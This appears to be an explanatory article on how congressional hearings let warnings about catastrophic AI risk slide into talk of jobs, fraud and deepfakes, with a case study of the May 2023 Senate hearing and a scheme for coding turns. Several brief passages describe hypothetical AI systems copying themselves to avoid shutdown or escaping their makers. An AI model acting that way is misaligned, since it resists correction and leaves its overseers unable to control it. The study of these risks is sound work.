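# How expert testimony on catastrophic AI risk gets displaced by familiar harms

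## Catastrophic risk, familiar harms and how a legislative hearing works

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduces the statement. People who share the signatories' fear have also taken it to legislatures, most visibly the US Congress, where discussion can turn to more familiar harms such as job losses, deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio of real people), threats to children's safety online or higher electricity bills. Displacement occurs when a discussion that opened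 on catastrophic risk moves to a harm like these before anyone has dealt with the catastrophic question. People disagree about how often this happens and whether it is a failing.

### Two kinds of harm

AI could cause a catastrophe in two main ways. The first is misuse, where people use AI to make weapons that kill on a large scale. An AI system might guide a small group through the design of a pathogen, or help an army build a new nerve agent. The second is loss of control, where an AI system pursues a goal its makers never intended and people cannot stop or correct it. Such a system might copy itself to outside computers to avoid a shutdown. Governments and companies might also gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. This might not kill anyone, so the definition includes a lasting loss of control as well as death.

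A familiar harm has already happened to identifiable people, or resembles one that has. For example, a clerk loses a job to software, a pensioner wires money to a caller who has cloned a grandchild's voice, or a teenager finds that classmates are sharing a fake nude picture. Legislators can name people who have suffered these harms, and may well have met some of them.

Familiar harms can also be very large. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, and they gave inequality and unemployment a better than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. But the study sets a low bar for "catastrophic". More than $100 billion in damage qualifies, as do more than a million deaths, so severe enough layoffs could count even if nobody died. Other harms, such as cyberattacks,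 range from familiar to catastrophic. Criminals who lock up one hospital's computers cause a familiar harm, while an attack that cut a whole country's power and water for months could kill on a catastrophic scale. A legislator who asks about "cyberattacks" may mean either.

### How far experts disagree

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts on the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Much of the disagreement about danger is therefore likely to be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters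 would push governments to adopt protective rules before a death toll could climb so high. The median expert thought a smaller disaster much more likely, giving a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

Medians hide how widely individual estimates vary. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through their differences. The worried side, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower. Specialists differ as widely among themselves. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the same technology, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)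 lists Bengio's personal estimate as 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since some people on that list use "doom" to mean extinction and others a permanent loss of power.

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, a difference that arises when a minority gives very high numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions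 presupposed the existential-risk point of view. His objection gives some reason to doubt the exact percentages, but it does less to explain why experts who face the same question give such different answers.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so no one can settle how likely one is by counting past cases. A committee can therefore find a well-qualified witness for almost any level of alarm, and the testimony it hears depends heavily on who chooses the witnesses.

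### How a hearing runs

Each committee of Congress can act only on the subjects in its jurisdiction, which its chamber sets. AI falls within the jurisdiction of many committees. A judiciary committee tends to approach it as a matter of law and liability, while an armed services committee tends to approach it as a matter of weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified in May 2023 before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

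In the House, members and their staff propose witnesses, but the chair, who belongs to the majority party, makes the final choice. The minority may call its own witnesses on at least one day. Most witnesses come willingly, and a committee can compel the rest to appear with a subpoena. Committees may also put witnesses under oath, but most rarely do so outside investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The Senate has separate rules but runs its hearings in much the same way.

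A witness testifies first in writing and then in person. The written statement can be long and is often submitted 24 to 48 hours before the hearing. Staff summarise it, draft questions from it and may give copies to the press. At the hearing, the witness has only about five minutes, by custom, to summarise it aloud. An expert who wants to explain how an AI system might come to resist its operators, and why the usual safeguards might fail, has to do it in that time or trust that members have read the statement.

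Under House rules, every member may then question each witness for five minutes. But committees usually apply the five minutes to the whole panel, as *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process* explains, so a member facing four witnesses has little more than a minute for each. Some committees alternate between the parties in order of seniority, and others call members in order of arrival. A committee can vote for longer questioning, up to an hour split equally between the parties. Without such a vote, twenty members take up to an hour and forty minutes, and the subject can change every five minutes. Members don't have to continue the previous member's line of questioning, so discussion of a warning may end when one member's time runs out, even though nobody decided to drop it.

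After the hearing, staff may draft further written questions, which Congress calls questions for the record, and the committee can print the answers with the transcript. These follow-ups draw far less attention than the hearing itself, but anyone who wants to know whether a committee dealt with a warning has to read them, along with the written statement.

A select committee of the British House of Commons normally opens an inquiry by publishing terms of reference and inviting written evidence from anyone. Witnesses then go more or less straight to questions, which members usually divide by theme beforehand, with no fixed five-minute turns. The committee then publishes a report, and by convention the government replies within two months. A subject that gets lost in one session can therefore come back in a later one or in the report.

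### What hearings are for

The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* calls hearings the "principal formal method" by which committees collect and analyse information early in policy-making. Political scientists agree that members use hearings for this, and also to promote their party's agenda and to be seen taking a position.

The fullest evidence on the first use comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?*, for which Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You gathered records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Government officials made up a quarter of the witnesses, while corporations supplied about 9% and think tanks and universities about 8%. The political scientists also counted words in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 that tend to accompany analysis, defined as claims about a policy that evidence could show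 to be false. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and people from religious bodies used the lowest.

The gap is modest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, an official used about 32 more of these words than a citizen did, and a word count doesn't measure the quality of the analysis. Still, the distinction between analysis and testimony from experience matters a good deal for AI. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot can testify from experience. Nobody can do that about extinction, so a witness on catastrophic risk can offer only analysis.

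Committees look for analysis more when they are exploring a subject with no bill in front of them. Ban and colleagues found that officials and researchers make up a larger share of the witnesses at that stage. Once there is a bill, the committee hears from more labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, who can say how their members will react to it. When the president's party does not control the House, the share of officials falls by 2.6 percentage points and that of researchers rises by about two.

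Congress's in-house expertise also seems to matter. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on new technologies. At the two House committees that had relied on it most, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then dropped by at least 24% relative to other committees. This suggests that the committees did not make up for the lost advice by inviting more outside experts, and they seem to have become worse at finding them, though two committees are weak evidence for a general rule.

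Members can also use their five minutes to give a speech. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park counts a statement as grandstanding if it praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a position on a policy, or asks a question meant to embarrass a witness. Park had 169 trained online workers compare pairs of paragraphs and pick the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Park then used a statistical model that learned from their choices to score about a million statements from 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016 on a scale from 0 to 100.

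The same member grandstanded more when in the minority, by 0.6 points when the president's party did not control the House and by 1.3 points when it did. Members also grandstanded more on committees for foreign affairs and national security, where the president holds most of the power. Park argues that members who cannot change policy make speeches instead. These shifts are small compared with the variation in a typical member's score, which is about 4.3 points from one two-year Congress to another. The scores are also relative, so they don't measure how common grandstanding is.

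They also don't track the subject of a speech. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) opens with a House hearing on the response to Hurricane Ida. Representative Ralph Norman used his time for questioning the head of the federal disaster agency to talk about the border, inflation and Afghanistan. He was both grandstanding and changing the subject. A member who hears a warning about extinction and then politely asks for the latest forecast of job losses has also changed the subject, but would get a low grandstanding score.

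Speeches may help members win votes. In the same paper, Park found that a one-point rise in a member's score was correlated with a gain of 0.07 percentage points in vote share at the next election, while success in passing laws made no detectable difference. Most members' scores move by less than five points between terms, so the associated gain would usually be about a third of a percentage point at most, too little to matter in a safe seat. Still, there is little sign that voters reward a member for spending five minutes drawing out a difficult witness.

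The subject of the hearing also matters. *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Jonathan Lewallen, Ju Yeon Park and Sean Theriault, 2024) reports more grandstanding when a committee examines a problem than when it considers solutions or how to carry them out. An early hearing on whether AI could escape human control is likely to be about a problem, with no bill attached. If both sets of findings carry over to AI, the hearings most likely to include a researcher's warning are also those where members are most inclined to make speeches.

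## What displacement is and how it can be measured

Displacement occurs when a member or witness raises a question about catastrophic risk and the discussion moves to a familiar harm before anyone addresses it. A short response counts as addressing it, such as a witness giving an estimate or admitting to having no idea, or a member explaining why the committee should leave the subject alone. Motive does not matter, because a member who misunderstands a warning can displace it as completely as one who wants to avoid it.

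As an example of displacement, suppose a witness tells a committee that a future AI system could escape its makers and kill most of humanity. The chair calls this alarming, says that call centres in the district are already laying people off, and asks what Congress should do for those workers.

In a case of neglect, nobody raises catastrophic risk. A committee might spend a morning on AI in hospitals and hear only about wrong diagnoses and billing fraud. Calling different witnesses might fix neglect, but it would do less about displacement, which happens when a witness has already warned of the risk.

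Translation keeps part of the warning. A member might ask whether the company that built the escaped system should have to pay for the deaths. The question still includes the escape and the deaths, though a lawsuit requires courts and survivors. One way to tell translation from displacement is to check whether the proposed remedy would affect the catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit might make a company more careful beforehand, while retraining call-centre staff would make no difference.

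A member who openly disbelieves the witness might say nobody has shown that a machine would resist being switched off, and ask for evidence. A chair who deliberately prioritises other business might say that extinction needs its own hearing and that the committee has two hours to finish a fraud bill. Either way, the witness knows where the committee stands and can argue back. Because a later hearing is easy to promise, it is worth checking whether the committee held one.

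### The Senate exchange of 16 May 2023

Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023 includes a short example of displacement. He appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of current AI methods. Before any witness spoke, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, called mass job loss "perhaps the biggest nightmare" in his opening statement (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

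Each senator then had seven minutes for questions. Blumenthal first asked Altman about independent testing of AI models, then returned to "the jobs issue". He quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of unemployment, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman "what your biggest nightmare is and whether you share that concern".

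The senator himself changed the subject. He was the first to mention human extinction aloud, when he read out the quotation, but he replaced it with unemployment before Altman could reply. His interpretation doesn't fit the source, Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. Right after the quoted sentence, Altman compared machine intelligence with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe".

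Altman could have corrected Blumenthal's change of subject, since Blumenthal had asked for his biggest nightmare as well as his view on jobs, but he answered only about jobs. He said AI would automate some jobs away and create better ones, and the government would have to do most of the work of softening the change. The closest he came to the danger in the quotation was to call GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, "a tool, not a creature" and say that people had a great deal of control over it. But his warning had been about superhuman systems, which GPT-4 was not.

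Blumenthal then asked Montgomery and Marcus for their reactions to "those questions". Montgomery responded to "the jobs point" by describing IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus returned to the testing of models, then said that AI would replace a large fraction of human jobs in the long run. He was unsure whether he was allowed to comment on Altman's answer, but ended by saying that "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment". Marcus said that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was, and that it would be relevant to find out. Nobody else in the exchange tried to return to the question of catastrophic risk.

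Blumenthal asked whether Altman cared to respond. Altman spoke about jobs again, then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which "could happen a lot of different ways". He did not say how and did not mention extinction. Blumenthal thanked him, praised OpenAI and IBM for coming, and did not ask what the harm might be. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, then asked whether AI could be used to predict and sway voters.

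The transcript doesn't show why Blumenthal read the warning as he did. He may have misunderstood it or wanted to get to the subject that worried him most. He doesn't seem to have thought the larger danger absurd, because near the end of the hearing he said it "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate".

Later in the same hearing, Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us", and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed licences for the most capable models, independent audits and a set of safety tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape. Marcus proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs, an agency with the power to recall products, and more safety research. Montgomery spoke about disclosing training data and defining high-risk uses, but did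 not explain how either would stop someone from using AI to kill people.

Altman answered a question about mass death when Senator Kennedy asked him one plainly. That makes it more likely that Blumenthal's mention of jobs shaped Altman's earlier answer. It isn't proof, because Kennedy asked for policies, and a company head may find it easier to offer policies in public than to voice fears.

Altman also prioritised current risks deliberately at the hearing. Marcus had said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think AI had reached that stage. Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks, called this appropriate, and urged the senators to make time for more capable systems too. Because he stated this priority openly, a senator who disagreed could have challenged it.

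### Counting the turns

One exchange can't show how often this happens. To find out, a researcher could list every turn in hearing transcripts, where a turn is one member's question to one witness, the reply, and any follow-up on the same point. The researcher would then give each turn that opened on catastrophic risk one of five codes. The table applies this scheme to an invented hearing with 40 questions, 12 of them about catastrophe.

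| Code | When it applies | Turns (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Someone deals with the catastrophic question, if only to say "I don't know" | 4 |
| Translated | The reply recasts it as a familiar problem but keeps part of its content | 1 |
| Moved by the questioner | The member turns to a familiar harm first | 4 |
| Moved by the witness | The witness turns to a familiar harm first | 2 |
| Dropped | The question lapses, and neither of them turns to a familiar harm | 1 |

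Catastrophic risk accounts for 12 of the 40 questions, or 30%. The displacement rate is the share of turns opening on catastrophe that then moved, which is 6 of 12, or 50%.

The May 2023 exchange shows why the scheme needs two more rules. First, a turn should qualify if the member raises a catastrophic possibility anywhere in the question. Blumenthal's question began with jobs, so a coder who went by the first few words would file it under employment and never count it. Second, the code should record who changed the subject first. Altman's reply was entirely about jobs, but Blumenthal had already changed the subject to jobs, so the turn counts as moved by the questioner.

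Marcus brought up Altman's worst fear without being asked. Turns that a witness opens should be counted separately so that the share compares only questions with questions. Altman's reply to Marcus was too vague to count as an answer, and Blumenthal did not press him, so "dropped" fits best. Hawley's question about voters doesn't make this a moved turn, because he was starting his own seven minutes. If a turn counted as moved whenever a new questioner brought a new subject, the hearing format alone would produce a high rate. A researcher should still report the dropped turns. In the invented hearing, counting them raises the proportion of lost questions to 7 out of 12, or 58%.

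Openly disbelieving a warning and deliberately prioritising other issues both count as answers, because someone has addressed the warning. It would still be sensible to flag these answers, since a committee could put off every warning and have a displacement rate of zero. A hearing in which nobody mentions catastrophe has no displacement rate, because there are no warnings to divide by. Recording it as 0% would make it look as though the committee had answered every warning.

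The transcript of the spoken hearing is also incomplete evidence, because four senators, including Blumenthal and Kennedy, sent Altman written questions afterwards. If one of those questions dealt with the warning, the committee displaced it only temporarily, and a careful study would report both the displacement at the hearing and the later question.

### Why a low share proves little

Counting how much of a hearing or committee report is about catastrophe would be much quicker, but a low figure can have quite different causes. In the invented hearing, the witnesses ended up discussing catastrophe, at least in part, in only five of the 40 turns, or 12.5%. Another committee might ask 40 questions, five of them about catastrophe, and get straight answers to those five. Its figure would also be 12.5%, even though nothing had been displaced.

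A study of US state governments has this problem. Eighteen states had published reports by committees set up to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur et al., 2026) compares these reports with the AI Risk Repository, an MIT catalogue of risks drawn from 65 documents. AI pursuing its own goals against human ones appears in 48% of the documents and in none of the reports. Some other risks appear about as often in the reports as in the documents. Fraud and scams appear in 44% of the reports and 40% of the documents, and inequality and worsening jobs in 44% and 41%.

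The zero is informative because of the comparison with the research literature. None of the 18 reports discusses the welfare of AI systems either, but only 3% of the documents in the literature do. At that rate, one would expect about half a report, so finding none is unremarkable. For a topic that appears in 48% of the documents, one would expect eight or nine reports. This baseline is high, though, because the repository's compilers chose documents that set out to classify AI risks. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven.

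Even with a fair baseline, a reader could not tell neglect from displacement using the reports alone. Perhaps nobody raised loss of control at the committees' meetings, or someone did and the members turned to fraud, or the members discussed it fully and left it out of the report. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry, so the choice of witnesses may have mattered, but only a record of the meetings could show how members responded to any warning.

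The displacement rate needs its own baseline, because members often change the subject. In the invented hearing, the other 28 questions were about jobs, fraud and similar matters. If members or witnesses changed the subject before dealing with 14 of them, the rate for ordinary subjects would also be 50%, and catastrophic risk would have been displaced no more often than anything else. If they did so with only seven, the ordinary rate would be 25%, half the rate for catastrophic risk.

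Even that gap could be due to chance. If the 13 moved turns were spread at random over the 40 questions, six or more would fall among the 12 on catastrophe about one time in eight. Twelve turns are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, since a standard 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from about 25% to 75%. Narrowing it to ten points either way would take about 96 turns on catastrophe, or eight hearings with as many as this one. In practice it would probably take more, because turns in the same hearing share a chair and a panel and so aren't independent.

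### When coders disagree

People who read the same reply often disagree about whether it was an answer. For *Did they answer?*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) took the first 50 questions and replies from each of 20 congressional hearings held between 2013 and 2019. They had 68 online workers judge whether the witness had answered, shifted the question or said that he or she couldn't answer, and whether the witness was sincere. Each of the 1,000 pairs had three to seven valid judgements, and the workers disagreed on 53.5% of the pairs.

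The workers agreed more about what the witness did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.652) than about the intention behind it (0.376), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is a good reason to code who changed the subject but not why. Leaving out motive doesn't solve the problem of disagreement, though, because the workers most often disagreed over whether a response was a direct answer or a dodge. Ferracane and colleagues could attribute little of the disagreement to bias, since workers who felt the same way about a witness agreed with one another only slightly more than the whole group did.

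With only 12 turns, a small disagreement between coders can change the displacement rate a lot. Suppose a second coder accepts ten of the first coder's codes but codes two of the six moved turns as translations. The coders agree on 83% of the turns, but the second coder's displacement rate is 33% (4 of 12) instead of 50% (6 of 12). Montgomery's reply to Kennedy could easily cause a disagreement like this. One coder might code it as dropped because she never mentioned killing, while another might code it as a translation into rules for high-risk uses.

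Coders can also disagree about which turns opened on catastrophe. If two of the 12 were about "cyberattacks" and one coder reads them as ordinary crime, that coder will count only ten. The rate becomes 40% if both of those turns had moved and 60% if neither had. It would therefore help to settle the list of catastrophic turns before anyone codes the replies, preferably with coders who see only the questions. A published rate should come with the range of rates different coders produced and their codes, so that others can check the hard cases.

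### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have measured this rate for AI hearings. The closest is *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which examines the narratives in six Senate hearings, including the one in May 2023, but doesn't count questions or track what became of them.

Most of the tools for counting displacement already exist. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) used software to pick out questions and answers in the transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings. The software told questions from answers correctly 87% of the time. The paper used the results to study differences between the parties, and its transcripts stop in April 2022, a year before Altman testified. Researchers are also still sorting politicians' replies by how clearly they answer. *PolERo* (2026) does this for Romanian presidents up to this year.

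A study of AI hearings would have to add the newer transcripts, mark which questions concern catastrophe, and code the questioner's part in each turn. Ferracane and colleagues had workers judge whether a question was hostile, friendly or neutral, but their labels could record a change of subject only by the witness. Under those labels, the exchange between Blumenthal and Altman would probably be coded as a direct answer to a question about jobs.

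## Limited attention and competition between issues

Committees, newspapers and voters can attend to only so many problems at once. Several theories of politics start from this limit. They suggest that a warning about extinction drops out of a discussion because another problem takes its place. Most of the evidence comes from wars, recessions and climate change, and it supports some parts of this explanation better than others.

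### How problems get on the agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems and not others get the attention of the press, the public or a legislature. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave the idea its first well-known test in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and newscasts that served the town. The importance voters gave to five campaign issues matched the amount of coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97. But five issues in one town are a narrow basis for a general theory, and a correlation can't show whether coverage shaped voters' priorities or the reverse.

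*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004), a review of the field, traces how later researchers also came to ask which aspects of an issue the press emphasises. AI can be high on the agenda even when extinction is absent from it. Someone who reads about AI and layoffs every day may come to think of AI as a very important problem, but one about jobs.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem fades. In the first stage of his "issue-attention cycle", a problem alarms only experts and interest groups. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and who would pay. Interest declines as they get discouraged or bored and a newer problem alarms them. In the last stage, the old problem gets only occasional attention, though the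 agencies and programmes created at the peak often survive. Downs's essay contains little data, so the cycle is better as a description of what can happen than as a forecast. It does suggest that a committee might drop a warning after understanding it quite well, because members have seen how expensive acting on it would be.

Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), treated public attention as a scarce resource. In their model, every forum has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can address at once. A newspaper has only so many pages, and a committee has only so many staff and hearing days. Problems compete for this space, and they need sustained drama to keep it. Success in one forum also helps a problem in others, since reporters cover hearings and members of Congress read the news.

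Different definitions of the same problem also compete. A hearing can stay on AI all morning while members decide whether AI is mainly a problem of jobs, fraud or survival. Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that people attend first to problems that affect them directly and have only some "surplus compassion" left for everything else. This would favour familiar harms, but a shortage of compassion for others can't fully explain why a committee member would ignore extinction, which would affect every member personally.

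A problem can get plenty of attention and still lead to no action. John Kingdon studied why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three largely separate "streams": officials notice problems, specialists work on policies, and elections and changes in public mood alter the politics. A proposal has its best chance when someone joins all three during a "policy window", a short period that might open after a disaster or an election. A witness who describes a frightening problem but proposes no policy therefore gives a committee only part of what it needs. Senator Kennedy's question about AI killing people may have got concrete answers in May 2023 because he asked for rules.

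Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), found that policy on a subject often changes little for years and then changes a lot quickly. For example, a joint committee of Congress whose members favoured civilian nuclear power controlled most of the policy on it for two decades. As public debate turned hostile around 1970, other committees took up the subject with their own witnesses and view of the problem. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. If AI policy works similarly, the attention a warning gets in a quiet year is a poor guide to how much it will get later.

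### Zhu's zero-sum model

These theories all imply that problems compete, but they don't quantify how much one problem loses when another gains. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that the public agenda is zero-sum, so an issue can gain attention only if others lose it. A US network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and people have limited time and limited ability to process information. Earlier studies had usually followed a single issue over time without accounting for competing issues. In a preliminary test on three issues, Zhu found that this approach overestimated the effect of coverage by 30% to 78%.

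The model treats people's concern as something that news coverage can recruit. For two issues, it is:

change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

P is the share of the public who name the first issue as the country's most important problem, and Q is the share who name the second. M and N are the numbers of news stories about the first and second issues. All four values are from the previous week. The first bracket is recruitment, in which stories about the first issue draw people away from the second. The second bracket is defection, in which people move the other way. The constants b and c measure how strongly each story attracts people. With more than two issues, each bracket becomes a sum over all the rivals.

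In an invented example, 10% of the public name a war as their main concern and 30% name the budget deficit. In one week there are 10 stories about the war and 20 about the deficit, and each story shifts 0.5% of the people concerned about the other issue to its own. The war gains 5% of the 30%, or 1.5 percentage points, and loses 10% of its 10%, or one point. Its share rises to 10.5%, and the deficit's falls to 29.5%.

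The gains shrink as the war's share grows, because there are fewer people left to win over and more to lose. If the coverage stays the same, the war's share settles at 13.3%, a third of the combined 40%, matching its third of the stories. An issue with no stories can't gain share, however serious it is.

Zhu tested the model on the US budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the economic recession, over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. The news data came from the front page of the New York Times and three evening newscasts, and the data on public concern came from 16 national polls. Only two of the six recruitment effects were positive and statistically significant, so the results did not show competition between every pair of issues. Coverage of the deficit and coverage of the war each drew people away from the other issue, with coefficients of about 0.5. Public concern shifted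 toward the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, toward the deficit around the federal government shutdown that October, and toward the war again as the fighting approached.

By contrast, news about the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession. Zhu suggests this was because reporters often speculated about damage to the economy. Stories about the recession seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but neither effect was statistically significant. Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, including these two.

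The results also call for caution because at least two-thirds of the weekly figures on public concern are estimates for weeks between polls, and the three issues made up only about 40% of what people named. Asking for the *most* important problem also creates some of the competition, since a person who switches to naming the war has to stop naming the deficit even if the deficit worries them as much as before. Zhu answers this last objection by noting that people who may name as many issues as they like still name no more than four or five on average.

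*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) covers a much longer period, using Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. It found that issues mainly competed, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over the six decades. Issues about material security were more likely to compete with one another, while issues about non-material values were more likely to rise together. This is good evidence that competition is normal, though it comes from the same kind of survey question.

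The recession result may matter more for AI than the general rule does. Job losses and loss of human control are both AI issues, so a news story about one can easily mention the other. Coverage of extinction might then raise concern about jobs, as coverage of the war and other rival issues raised concern about the recession in Zhu's study. Coverage of the recession did not clearly raise concern about those issues in return. If the same pattern holds for AI, people who warn about extinction may be helping to put employment on the agenda.

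### Minutes in a hearing and over a year

Unless the chair lets a hearing run over, members can spend more time on one subject only by spending less on others. Suppose a committee meets for two hours and statements take up the first 30 minutes. That leaves 90 minutes for questions, or five minutes each for 18 members. If 18 of those minutes would go to catastrophic risk, 72 are left for everything else. If two members who had planned to ask about catastrophic risk instead use their full turns on deepfakes, the time for catastrophic risk drops from 18 minutes to eight.

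Over a year, the committee can hold more hearings. The table follows an invented legislature in which interest in AI grows quickly.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI hearings | 10 | 25 |
| Minutes of questions | 900 | 2,250 |
| Minutes on catastrophic risk | 180 | 270 |
| Minutes on other AI subjects | 720 | 1,980 |
| Share on catastrophic risk | 20% | 12% |

Catastrophic risk's share falls from 20% to 12%, yet members spend 50% more time on it. Interest in familiar harms might be the reason the legislature held 15 more hearings, and some of the extra time went to catastrophic risk. A researcher would need to measure the time spent on each issue as well as its share, because anyone who looked only at the share would conclude that familiar harms had crowded out catastrophic risk.

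The extra hearings still take time that members and staff could have spent on another subject, but Congress as a whole has room for many hearings. The records collected by Ban and colleagues show an average of about 1,250 a year between 1960 and 2018, so 15 more on AI would add just over 1%. In later work, Baumgartner and Jones point out that committees let Congress handle many subjects in parallel, while its leaders and the full chambers can take up only a few at a time. Attention is therefore likely to be scarcer for votes on bills than for hearings. It may also be scarce within a committee if only a few of its staff understand AI.

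Limited time explains why a committee spends few minutes on a warning, but it is a weaker explanation of why the warning goes unanswered. A witness can say "I don't know" in a few seconds, and Altman had time to give an estimate in May 2023. Committees can also send written questions afterwards, which take up no hearing time. Limited time forces a committee to leave something out, but other explanations are needed for what it leaves out.

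### The finite pool of worry

Some psychologists think that worry is limited too. If they are right, a member who becomes more worried about deepfakes would become less worried about extinction, and more hearings would not help. This idea is called the "finite pool of worry", a term that the Association for Psychological Science credits to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. In their 1991 paper, they studied whether people prefer emotional events close together or spread out, and argued that people have a limited but renewable capacity for coping with such events. The claim that worry about one risk reduces worry about another goes further than their argument.

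Writing about climate change, Weber (2006) argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that statistics about a distant danger rarely worry them. Weber warned that making the danger more vivid to raise concern about it could reduce concern about other risks.

Weber's main evidence was an experiment by Hansen, Marx and Weber with farmers in Argentina. The farmers made decisions about crops in two imaginary scenarios and rated their worry about politics, the climate, and the prices of supplies and crops from 0 to 10. The scenarios were identical except that the second included a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. In the second scenario, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about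 the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

The experiment fits the idea of a finite pool of worry, but it also fits a simpler explanation. A farmer who has just read a bad forecast may reasonably decide that politics matters less to this season's planting. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* treats this "rational prioritization" as a separate mechanism from limited emotional resources. The difference would matter in a legislature, because a better argument might change a member's priorities but couldn't sway a member who has run out of worry.

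Weber also described a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a risk take one step against it and then stop. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray often stop looking for others. In Argentina, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or have crop insurance. The farming evidence is weaker, because farmers with stored grain may need insurance less. But if the bias is real and applies to politicians, legislators might pass a law against deepfakes, feel that they had dealt with AI, and worry less about extinction, even though the law did nothing to prevent it.

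### Tests during Covid-19 and a war

The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a much larger test. It was new, frightening and impossible to avoid, so if people have a limited capacity for worry, their worry about climate change should have fallen in 2020.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The average answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", perceived seriousness fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans had caused it. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown,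 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the world and 33% chose Covid-19. For the UK alone, 42% chose climate change and 43% chose Covid-19.

Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months after, a fall of 56%. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, far too few to have diluted the climate share by this much. People seem to have tweeted less about the climate, even though they thought it as serious as before.

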